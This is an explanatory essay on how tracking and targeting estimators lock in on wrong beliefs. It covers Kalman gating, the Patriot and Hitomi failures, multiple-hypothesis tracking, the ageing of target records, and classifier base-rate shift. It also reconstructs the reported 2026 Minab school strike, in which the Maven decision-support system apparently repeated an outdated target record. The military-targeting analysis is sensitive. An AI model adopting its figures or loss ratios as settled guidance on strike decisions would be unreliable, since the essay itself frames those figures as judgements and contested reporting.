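Most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter. It predicts the object's position, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. If P is the variance the filter assigns to its prediction and R is the variance it assigns to the sensor, the fraction it moves, called the gain, is P/(P + R). When P is much smaller than R, the estimate hardly moves.

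Suppose a sensor has a typical error of 8 m and its measurement lies 40 m from the predicted position. A filter that estimates the typical error of its prediction at about 18 m has a gain of 0.84 and moves its predicted position 34 m towards the measurement. If the filter estimated that error at 6 m, its gain would be 0.36 and it would move the position only 14 m.

Before this step, however, a tracker normally applies a gate, which discards measurements too far from the prediction. Radar also picks up birds, waves and other vehicles, and without a gate any of these could drag the estimate away. A common gate is three standard deviations of the expected discrepancy:

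accept the measurement if |measured − predicted| ≤ 3 × √(P + R)

For the less confident filter, the square root is 20 m, so the gate extends to 60 m and the filter accepts the measurement. For the more confident filter, the square root is 10 m, so the gate ends at 30 m. This filter discards the measurement and leaves its estimate unchanged. If its confidence was misplaced, it has rejected the correction it needed, and it will do the same next time.

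Filters can become overconfident even without double counting. The basic Kalman filter assumes that motion and measurement follow straight-line formulas, and most practical versions approximate curved ones. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) explains that the real errors then shrink much more slowly than the computed ones, which leaves the filter "less able to correct itself". The effect is stronger with precise sensors, because the approximation then accounts for more of the total error, so a better sensor can make this kind of lock-in more likely. Engineers call it divergence when the error fails to shrink over time, and *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) names underestimating that error as a particular cause.

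### Two failures of gating

A gate can also be in the wrong place. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to the system's clock.

After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot's computer calculated a "range gate", the region where the missile should appear next, and then processed only radar returns from that region. An object found there counted as a confirmed Scud. The computer lost a little precision whenever it converted its running time into the form the calculation needed, and it lost more the longer it ran. The gate was off by 55 m after 8 hours and by 137 m after 20, which was enough to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been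 running for about 100 hours, and its gate was off by 687 m.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The army had learned of the drift from Israeli data two weeks before the attack and had warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how many hours that meant. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The Patriot failed to engage a real missile, which is a different error from attacking a bus, but its gate let through only evidence that confirmed the computer's prediction. The computer never processed objects outside the gate, so they could not show that the prediction was wrong.

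The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi is a closer match to the overconfident filter. It estimated its orientation from gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and a star tracker, which recognises star patterns. According to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), an account of the satellite's loss by the Japanese space agency JAXA, Hitomi completed a turn on 26 March 2016 and restarted its Kalman filter with a high gain so that the estimate would settle quickly. The filter's estimate of the gyroscopes' drift jumped to 21.7 degrees per hour. The estimate had also jumped after earlier turns, but star tracker data had soon brought it back down. This time the star tracker dropped out for a few minutes, and a drift error of that size adds up to a full degree in under three minutes.

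When the star tracker on the Hitomi satellite came back online, it gave the correct direction. But the designers had set the software to reject star tracker readings that differed from the running estimate by more than 1 degree, and it kept rejecting them for hours. The control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was turning, and its attempt to stop the rotation set the satellite turning. The wheels that steered the satellite neared their limit, the backup thrusters fired with wrong settings, and Hitomi spun faster until its solar panels broke off.

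The 1-degree rule seemed reasonable. JAXA gives three reasons for it: the star tracker had occasional bursts of noise, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate on their own, and controllers on the ground could step in. The high gain helped the filter settle quickly, which left more time for observation. But it also made the filter very responsive, which let in the bad value, and the 1-degree rule, meant to keep the filter stable, then preserved that value. An onboard sun sensor might have exposed the error, but the software didn't use it to determine direction.

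### Keeping the gate open to correction

One remedy is to add process noise, an allowance for things the motion model leaves out, such as a driver who brakes. At each radar scan the filter adds a fixed amount to P. While it discards measurements, P keeps growing and the gate widens. In the example above, the gate has to widen from 30 m to 40 m, so P + R must grow from 100 to 178 square metres. This takes 78 scans if the filter adds 1 square metre per scan, and four if it adds 20.

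The larger allowance makes the track less steady. Once the filter has settled, the smaller allowance gives a gain of about 0.12 and the larger one about 0.42. A false echo 20 m from a parked truck then moves the estimate by about 2 m with the smaller allowance and by more than 8 m with the larger. A related remedy, covariance inflation, multiplies the variance by a chosen factor, which according to *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* typically needs extensive fine-tuning.

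A softer gate keeps surprising measurements but trusts them less. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes one for a spacecraft that uses a single camera to steer by an object it has never seen before. When a measurement exceeds the limit, the filter raises the sensor's assumed variance in proportion to the excess:

adjusted R = R × max(1, d²/T)

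Here d² is the squared discrepancy divided by its expected variance, and T is the limit. With T set to 9, or three standard deviations, the overconfident filter from the example has d² = 16 and multiplies R by 1.8. Its estimate then moves about 10 m towards the measurement instead of staying where it was. A wild reading 400 m away would move the estimate by little more than 1 m. This handles stray echoes reasonably well, but if the track really is 400 m off, the filter will correct it very slowly.

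Consistency alarms instead check whether the discrepancies are as large as the filter predicts. If the filter estimates its errors correctly, d² averages about 1 for a single measured quantity, and a much higher average means that the filter is overconfident. But *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that nearly all such checks in practice use only the measurements that passed the gate, which look more consistent than the full set. With a gate of three standard deviations and a correct filter, the average falls only slightly, to 0.97. With the same gate and a filter that predicts discrepancies half their real size, the average is 4 over all measurements but about 2.2 over the accepted ones. If the gate rejects every measurement, the alarm has no data.

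Counting the rejections solves this with little effort. A correct filter with that gate rejects about 0.3% of genuine measurements, while the filter that estimates its errors at half their true size rejects about 13%. Getting somebody to act on the count is still difficult. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* reports that Hitomi was programmed to warn the ground when its two sensors disagreed, but the controllers were no longer watching as closely by then and overlooked the warning. Controllers will also stop paying attention to an alarm that goes off too often.

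### Labels fixed too early

The uncertainty behind a label can be lost in a target record or when one program passes a result to another. Suppose an image classifier gives a vehicle a 70% chance of being military. The three contrary reports would lower this to under 4%. But if the classifier passes on only the label "military vehicle", the next program has to assume a starting probability. If it assumes 99%, the reports lower the probability only to 61%, and if it assumes 100%, they don't lower it at all.

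Evidence can also be lost when software reduces each sensor's reading to a vote before combining them. Suppose two sensors slightly favour "military", each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a third strongly favours "civilian", with a ratio of 10. If each sensor gets one vote, "military" wins by two to one. If the software instead starts from even odds and multiplies the ratios, the probability of "military" is about 13%.

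The remedy is to pass likelihoods or probabilities along the whole chain and choose a label only when somebody has to decide. This uses more storage and bandwidth, but only a little if each object carries a single number. A greater difficulty is that the probabilities have to be accurate. A classifier's 70% is useful downstream only if about 70% of the objects given that score turn out to be military.

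Tracking raises the same problem over time. An army truck and a baker's van go under a bridge close together, and two vehicles come out. The software calculates a 55% probability that the truck is now in front. A simple tracker then assigns the truck's whole history to the front vehicle. If that vehicle later stops at a series of shops, the tracker can't correct the identification, because it didn't keep the possibility that the two had changed places.

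Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps both versions. Donald Reid set out the method in a 1979 paper, as the interview *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong and Reid, 2024) recounts. The tracker forms rival accounts of which measurement belongs to which object and compares them over several scans. If the van is nine times as likely as the truck to stop at shops, the 55% falls to 12%, the other account rises to 88%, and the truck's history passes to the vehicle behind. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) reviews the method's use in surveillance. Aboard the Vincennes, it could also have kept open the possibility that the military transponder reply came from another aircraft at the airfield.

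The number of possible accounts grows quickly. Five vehicles that merge and then separate can be matched up in 120 ways, and if they merge and separate twice, there are 14,400 combinations. Matching measurements to tracks is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and *DeepDA* (2019) adds that postponing the choice makes a tracker less able to work in real time. A weapon defending a ship may not have time to wait for several more scans.

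Practical systems therefore delete unlikely accounts. *Multi-Object Tracking with Deep Learning Ensemble for Unmanned Aerial System Applications* (2021) describes a version for drones that stores the rival tracks as a tree, keeps them active until the ambiguity is resolved, and deletes the improbable ones. Deleting an account sets its probability to 0, so later evidence can't raise it. Evidence 500 times as likely under one account as under its rivals would raise that account from 1% to 83%, but not if the software has already deleted it. Keeping a summary of deleted accounts, or reopening the search when the remaining ones all fit badly, reduces this risk but takes more memory and computing.

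### The hypothesis nobody listed

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the hypotheses on a list. If the true one is missing, the others still receive all the probability, however badly they fit. Suppose a classifier can label objects only as tanks or army trucks, and its camera photographs a combine harvester. The image would be very unusual for a tank (likelihood 0.001) and even more unusual for a truck (0.0001). Starting from even odds, the program calculates a 91% probability that the object is a tank. More pictures of the harvester from the same side will tend to raise this figure.

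Adding a class for "none of these" changes the result. If this class has a prior of only 5%, and such an image has a likelihood of 0.05 among the other things that might be standing in a field, the probability of "none of these" is 83% and the probability of "tank" falls to 16%.

But someone has to define "everything else," and the answer depends heavily on the definition. If the class is too broad, it includes tanks under camouflage nets, since they also fit the description of a tank poorly. An enemy could exploit this by making its vehicles look odd. If the class is too narrow, it misses the harvester. Even so, a poor estimate for the class is usually better than leaving it out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

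Robots have a version of this problem when they estimate their own position. In the "kidnapped robot" problem, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, someone moves a robot without its software registering the move, and the robot has to recover from a badly wrong estimate. A filter that keeps one best guess with a margin of error cannot represent several distant possibilities at once, but a particle filter can, because it keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. Programmers often scatter a few guesses at random across the map so that one may land near the robot's true position. Most of the time these random guesses don't help, and occasionally they make the estimate jump to a place that merely looks similar.

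### Misjudged sources

A likelihood ratio depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose a working sensor reads "civilian" at 80% of civilian sites and 20% of military ones, which gives a ratio of 4. If there is an even chance that the sensor is broken and gives random readings, it reads "civilian" at 65% of civilian sites and 35% of military ones, and the ratio drops to 1.86. One "civilian" reading from each of three such sensors lowers the probability that a site is military from 0.95 to 0.75. If the sensors were known to work, the same readings would lower it to 0.23.

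Either figure may be right, depending on how reliable the sensors are. A system that rates good sensors as unreliable stays at 0.75 when it should have given up its first assumption. If it rates unreliable sensors as good, three faulty readings are enough for it to clear a site that is probably military.

*Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) describes an extension of Bayesian fusion that adds a variable for whether a reading is spurious. The software then estimates the type of site and the state of the sensor together. If a sensor reads "civilian" at a site rated 95% likely to be military, the estimated chance that the sensor is working falls from 50% to 32%. This inference is sound because surprising readings are more often faulty.

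The software makes a mistake if it then lowers the weight of that same reading because the sensor now looks less reliable. It already allowed for a possible fault when it used the ratio of 1.86, so the original belief about the site counts twice. The analysts who dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception may have reasoned in a similar way. To avoid double counting, the software can estimate the state of the site and the reliability of the sensor together, or engineers can rate each source only on cases where somebody later established the truth by other means. Such cases are scarce in war, and a source that does well on roads may do badly in towns. Human reports are harder still to assess. As of 2020, *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* called research on modelling their uncertainty "quite young".

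### Stability and responsiveness

Most of these remedies also make an estimate easier for noise and deception to move. Suppose 80% of civilian sites and 20% of military ones have washing lines, so that a washing line has a ratio of 4 in favour of the site being civilian. If the enemy finds out and puts washing lines at 80% of its bases, the ratio falls to 1. Software that still uses 4 will mistake real bases for civilian sites because of a few props. Software that switches to 1 can no longer be fooled this way, but a family's washing line no longer helps protect its house. Crowe similarly gave little weight to the Iranian airliner's civilian code.

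Decoys can also exploit a system that revises its estimates too easily. If the system has classified a site as a farm but readily abandons that estimate, a wooden tank beside the farmhouse may draw fire. Readiness to revise is therefore not always good for civilians. They need an estimate that changes as much as the evidence warrants, which can mean ignoring a single strange image.

The right balance in tracking depends on how the object behaves. A filter set for a parked lorry will lose a turning car, but if it is set for the car instead, the lorry will appear to wander. Many trackers run a steady filter and a responsive one side by side and shift weight to whichever has predicted better. This eases the trade-off, but the shift takes a few measurements, and an enemy who knows the setting can manoeuvre before it is complete.

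A designer can also separate the estimate from the decision. The system should report 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.6, and some of the caution about attacking should come from setting the threshold higher than that. But a high threshold alone doesn't protect against an estimate that fluctuates if the system acts the first time the score crosses it. If a harmless vehicle's score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold on each look, and the looks are independent, it has a 63% chance of crossing at least once in a hundred looks. Combining all the looks into one estimate takes longer but is much safer than acting on the highest score.

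### Errors that engineers can already fix

Several causes of lock-in are ordinary engineering errors that developers can fix with known methods. They can cap probabilities below 1, stop counting labelled copies twice, pass on probabilities instead of labels, count the measurements a gate rejects, and widen the gate when measurements keep falling outside it. A tester can check each fix by feeding a program the same report three times or a steady series of readings just outside its gate. The Patriot's clock error also belongs in this group. Its developers had a correction nine days before the attack but didn't get it to Dhahran in time.

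Other causes have remedies that only limit the damage. Covariance intersection bounds the error when the overlap between two sources is unknown, but it also gives valid evidence less weight. Pruning keeps multiple-hypothesis tracking computationally feasible but risks deleting the correct hypothesis. No amount of process noise is correct for a vehicle whose driver may do anything. In 2024, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* still found no general way to prevent overconfidence in nonlinear filters while also improving their accuracy.

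A correct updating rule also depends on inputs that come from outside it. Somebody has to decide how quickly a stored assessment loses weight with age, and the likelihood ratios usually come from past data or expert judgment. If the true ratio for each contrary report is 4 but the system has learned 1.2, three reports lower the probability that the first assumption about a site is right only from 0.95 to 0.92. The assumption survives even though the program has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

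## Old target records and the decision to look again

A target record describes a site as it was when somebody last looked at it. If the army moves out the next week and a clinic moves in, the database entry stays the same. Records of buildings therefore need an allowance for unseen change, similar to the process noise in a tracker but covering years.

### How confidence should fall with age

Suppose a record is 95% reliable on the day an analyst writes it, and each year 3% of such sites switch to civilian use and never switch back. The probability that the record is still right after t years is

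0.95 × 0.97^t

After ten years this comes to about 70%. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, which varies with the type of site. A runway rarely becomes anything else, while a rented office may change tenants often.

| Age of record | 0.5% change a year | 3% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 years | 93% | 82% | 56% |
| 10 years | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| 20 years | 86% | 52% | 12% |

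A database without an ageing rule shows a 95% probability that a record is correct, whatever the record's age. If 3% of correct records become wrong each year, the true probability after ten years is about 70%. A planner who takes 1,000 ten-year-old records would therefore expect about 50 errors and get about 300. The inflated figure is also harder to overturn. A new report that is four times as likely if the site is civilian as if it is military lowers a probability of 70% to 37%, but lowers 95% only to 83%.

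The rule casts doubt even on the 700 records that are still right, so somebody has to look at those sites again before an attack. It also needs a realistic yearly rate, which a force can estimate by rechecking a random sample of its records. Rechecking only the doubtful ones would exaggerate the rate. A record's age must be measured from the last observation of the site. If approving a record resets its date, an entry that ten people have approved without looking at a picture will seem newer than one that nobody has touched.

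### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from about 150 to more than 175. Most of the dead were children. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have them.

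The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures found that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that a 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. By December 2025 a satellite had photographed people apparently playing in the yard. Air Force Times notes that Reuters also found the school's own website.

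American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The main one, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded the change in a software tool that wasn't linked to MIDB. The note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and nobody updated the database, although people reviewed the building several times.

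According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall had stood for at least two years and the playground markings for at least one. If both reports are right, the imagery may already have shown a school, and its age explains less than it seems to. Perhaps the picture was too coarse to show these features, or perhaps analysts used it only to confirm that the listed building was still there, which it was.

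Even if a pitch and playground markings were only 50 times as likely at a school as at a naval base, they would have lowered the estimated probability that the site was a naval base from 0.95 to 0.28, with no discount for the estimate's age. But the note describing them was in one system and the estimate was in another, so no updating formula could help until someone brought the two together.

### The warnings and the missing checks

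*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who told CNN that commanders had bypassed alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The alerts appeared in both the MIDB database and MARS, the automated system meant to replace it, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's report. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the "high-tier" records, which covered mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft that most directly threatened American forces. Many "low-tier" records, including the one for the school's site, were still out of date when the war began, some by ten years.

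This kind of alert is a crude ageing rule. It marks a record as old without lowering the probability that the record is right, and users can click past it. If most records on a target list carry the same alert, it doesn't help users choose which to check first.

Other checks could have caught the error. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the American military usually reviews its list of fixed targets chosen in advance again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but his sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. A reviewer who sees only the old picture has nothing odd to notice, so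 a comparison made only on request will tend to miss sites like this one.

American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder quotes a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command, the headquarters running the war, began vetting. Erfan reports that no official responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one. Zhang (2026) had reported the cut in July in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

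### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite imagery, radar, reports and other data in one program, suggests targets and helps staff match weapons to them. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it in Iran to identify its top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

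It is less certain whether Maven proposed the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Both may be true, because a program that draws on an old list can recommend an old target. In that case Maven repeated the record's classification and added no new evidence, though a planner might easily have mistaken the recommendation for independent confirmation.

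Maven also reduced hours of staff work on target lists to minutes. Erfan reports that some people at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but that it flagged nothing at Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company is right about its role, staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

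### Official statements and officials' accounts

The American government has said little on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in March only that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to DeCamp's (2026) *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Pentagon officials meant to withhold the internal report until after the November elections. A week later the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final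 decision.

The explanation of how the mistake happened comes mostly from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest version in September 2026, based on people involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) and Erfan's article in a partisan newsletter both retell Bloomberg's account, so they don't corroborate it. The report of the 2019 note may also rest on Bloomberg alone. The Decoder credits that story to the Los Angeles Times, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, gave its reply to Bloomberg, so the article probably came from Bloomberg too. CNN had three sources, though the same officials may have spoken to both CNN and Bloomberg.

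Erfan's headline goes further than his article by saying that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike. In the article, officials list outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

### Data, staffing and software

Of the possible causes, outdated data has the strongest evidence. Every detailed account, including the earliest, cites it. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that two people who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN in March that Central Command had built the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information. Satellite pictures support this independently of official statements.

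Short staffing and haste probably removed chances to catch the error, but nobody can say how many. Even a full team of ten would have had 100 targets each on the first day alone, and might not have reached a low-tier site in Minab. The shortage began before the recent cuts. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017. He also said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

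The case against the software is weaker and concerns what it did not do. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made it, since a program can compare pictures and search the internet far faster than people can. This is plausible, but those abilities only help if they are applied to every target, and Maven's speed let planners approve more targets than anyone could check. O'Connor quotes no official who thinks the systems malfunctioned. The former officials he cites say that the software largely did its job and that the people may have been unable to keep up.

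### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The program now rechecks the intelligence behind a target, flags anomalies, and helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also use more public information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

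The new check is useful to the extent that it brings in new evidence. A program that rereads the database entry and the same old picture will usually reach the same conclusion, while a recent image or a school's website can contradict the record. The Yeshiva World gives no figures for how many bad records the check catches or how many good ones it flags. Without both figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the check would have stopped the Minab strike or whether staff will learn to ignore it.

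Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags that a target listed as a base is a school, and an analyst drops the target, the record will still list a base until somebody edits it separately, and the next planner will start from the same mistake. A better design would correct the record whenever a flag is confirmed, with a person signing off on each correction.

Damage assessment could also have led to corrections. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the first two stages of the assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Leaders had not ordered that stage, and it had not begun by early July, according to the version of the article in Egypt Independent.

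### What another look is worth

A force cannot recheck every site at once, so it has to decide where to look next. In decision theory, the value of information is how much an observation improves the decision that follows. An observation has no value if none of its possible results would change that decision.

Suppose planners rate a strike on a civilian site as a loss of 100 and a missed military target as a loss of 10. This ratio is a moral judgment, and others would set it much higher. With these figures, striking is better only if the probability that the site is military exceeds 0.91. Suppose also that a new image would show signs of civilian use at 90% of civilian sites and 5% of military ones.

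If the record gives 0.95 and the planners believe it, they will strike without looking, at an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. If they look first and hold fire if they see signs of civilians, the expected loss falls to about 1, so they would value the image at 4.

Now suppose the record is ten years old and the correct figure is 0.70. Striking based on the old figure has an expected loss of 30, and looking first would cut it to 3.4. The image is therefore worth about 27, but the planners still calculate its value as 4. If the record gives 0.999, even clear civilian signs lower the estimate only to 0.98, which is above the threshold. The planners then calculate that the image has no value and won't ask for it, so records with the most unjustified confidence levels are the least likely to be checked again.

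Planners who can't agree on losses can use expected information gain instead, which is the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The same image has an expected gain of 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.95 and 0.55 bits at 0.70. A program that schedules sensors by this measure will return to old sites automatically, provided the database lowers their probabilities with age. But the measure doesn't account for the stakes, so an empty shed and a possible school get the same priority if they are equally uncertain.

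The order in which analysts refreshed the Iranian targets was only partly sensible, judged by the value of information. A force cannot hit a mobile launcher without knowing its current position, so an outdated record of one mostly leads to a wasted missile. An outdated record of a building is more dangerous because the missile will reach the right coordinates whoever is inside. Analysts could have checked the school without a drone, since the picture from December 2025 already existed. If comparing two pictures takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites takes about 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 people.

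### Searching where the map predicts targets

The more often drones fly over a suspected arms store, the more suspicious sightings they record there, and the same effect can make a whole map look right when it is wrong. Suppose two districts, east and west, are in fact alike, and a flight over either has a 10% chance of a suspicious sighting. An old map shows 80 targets in the east and 20 in the west, and the force divides its next 100 flights in the same proportion. On average, it gets eight sightings in the east and two in the west. This matches the map's four-to-one ratio, but the average sightings would match whatever ratio the map showed, because the force used the map to divide its flights.

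Counting sightings per flight fixes this, because both districts then have one sighting per ten flights. But this works only if some flights cover the west. If the map had listed no targets there, the force would have sent no flights and learned nothing about it. A scheduler can avoid this by reserving a share of its flights for places chosen at random, including those marked empty on the map. Most of these flights will find little, and commanders will be tempted to cut them in a short campaign.

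### The case for selective search

Some theorists think that a preference for congenial evidence can be rational. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, imagine someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and has to choose a newspaper. Their model gives each hypothesis and each source an angle. A source answers yes or no, and its chance of saying yes when a given hypothesis is true is

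cos²(½ × (source angle − hypothesis angle))

The closer a source lies to a hypothesis, the more reliably it confirms that hypothesis when it is true. The best source minimizes the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, the best source is neutral between them. As one becomes more likely, the best source lies closer to it, and Brody and colleagues call this shift confirmation bias.

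The name is a little misleading. In their main example, with a starting belief of 0.70, the best source under the formulas gives a yes 96% of the time if the favoured hypothesis is true and 68% of the time if it is false. A yes raises the belief to 0.77, but a no lowers it to 0.23, which reverses the conclusion. The searcher picks a test whose result the favoured hypothesis firmly predicts, then gives the answer its full weight. Wason's participants, by contrast, chose tests that could not expose their mistake.

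Brody and colleagues claim that a searcher who chooses a new source after every answer needs to remember only the latest answer, and that the chance of error falls exponentially, in this example from 30% to about 4.5% after ten answers. They contrast this with a single fixed source that barely separates the hypotheses, giving a yes 58% of the time under one and 47% under the other.

That is a weak baseline. By the paper's formula, ten answers from one fixed source aligned with the favoured hypothesis would bring the error to about 6%, and ten from one aligned with the rival hypothesis would bring it to about 14%. Both errors keep falling at the same exponential rate as the adaptive method's. Choosing a good source matters much more here than favouring one's own view. The saving in memory may matter to an animal, but a military database has plenty of storage.

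The argument also depends on assumptions that fit targeting poorly. The sources must be "incompatible", meaning that no single probability distribution covers them all and that the order of consulting them changes the conclusion. Two satellite pictures of the same yard support the same conclusion in either order, though the assumption may hold for people reading newspapers. The model also has only two hypotheses and keeps the truth fixed during the search, whereas a base can become a school.

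Brody and colleagues also assume that the searcher can choose any source. When only a few are available, the source that leaves the smallest error may not be the one that yields the most information. In their example, the prior is 0.70 and there are two sources. The first reduces the error from 30% to 27% and yields 0.031 units of information. The second yields 0.057 units but leaves the error at 30%, so it would not change the decision. A force choosing its last look before a strike would want the first source, while a force building a map for later use might reasonably prefer the second.

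Finally, every source must carry a true signal plus unbiased noise. Brody and colleagues warn that others can exploit this kind of search by designing evidence to mislead. This usually happens in war, often with decoys. A force can protect itself by also looking for things that the rival explanation predicts, such as children arriving in the morning at a site listed as a naval base.

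## What training on historical data can and cannot supply

The calculations so far assumed starting probabilities and likelihood ratios. In many targeting systems, both come from training. Developers give a program thousands of past examples, each labelled with an answer such as "military vehicle". The program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. It then applies what it learned to a war that may differ from the one in the examples.

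### A prior that nobody wrote down

Suppose the training set has 10,000 pictures of trucks, 8,000 of them military. The usual training method penalises wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are, and a program minimises the penalty by giving scores that match the frequencies in its examples. If a picture is so blurred that it shows only that the object is a truck, the best score for "military" is therefore 0.80. Nobody chose this figure or can look it up and correct it like an entry in a target record, because it isn't stored in any single setting.

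The program learns narrower associations in the same way. If most of the military trucks in the training data stood on sand and most of the civilian ones on streets, the program will rate a truck as more likely to be military when there is sand in the background. This works where the pattern holds, but not in a desert country where civilians also park on sand. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift.

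The simplest kind of change is in the base rate, the share of true targets among everything the system examines. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If half of 1,000 objects are targets, it flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 95% of its alarms are right. If only ten of the 1,000 are targets, it flags nine correctly and about 50 wrongly, so 15% of its alarms are right.

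| Share of targets | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The classifier distinguishes targets from other objects equally well in every row. A developer who tests it on a set with as many targets as non-targets will see only the result in the top row.

Bayes' rule gives a correction for scores when the base rate changes:

corrected odds = odds from the classifier × (odds of a target in use ÷ odds of a target in training)

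If half the training examples were targets but only one in a hundred objects the system sees in use is a target, the correction divides the odds that an object is a target by 99. A score of 0.95 then becomes a probability of 16%, and a score of 0.99 becomes 50%. A score has to be about 0.999 to reach the 91% that the planners in the earlier example needed before a strike. If nobody applies the correction, the odds are 99 times too high, and later evidence has to offset that error before it can correct any other.

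The correction works only if the scores were calibrated in the training conditions, so that, for example, 80% of the cases scored at 0.80 were targets. Targets and other objects must also look as they did in training. The hardest requirement is knowing the new base rate, which a developer can estimate from the alarms. If the system flags 5.85% of objects, and still catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, then 1% of the objects must be targets. But a small, unnoticed change in the false alarm rate can make this estimate badly wrong. If that rate has risen from 5% to 6%, the same calculation gives a base rate of 2.2% instead of 1%, and the developer will believe that 28% of flagged objects are targets when the true figure is 13%.

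### Labels that repeat an earlier judgement

A photograph can usually show that an object is a tank, but it cannot show whether a person belongs to an armed group or what a closed warehouse contains. Training labels for membership and contents therefore often record what an earlier analyst concluded.

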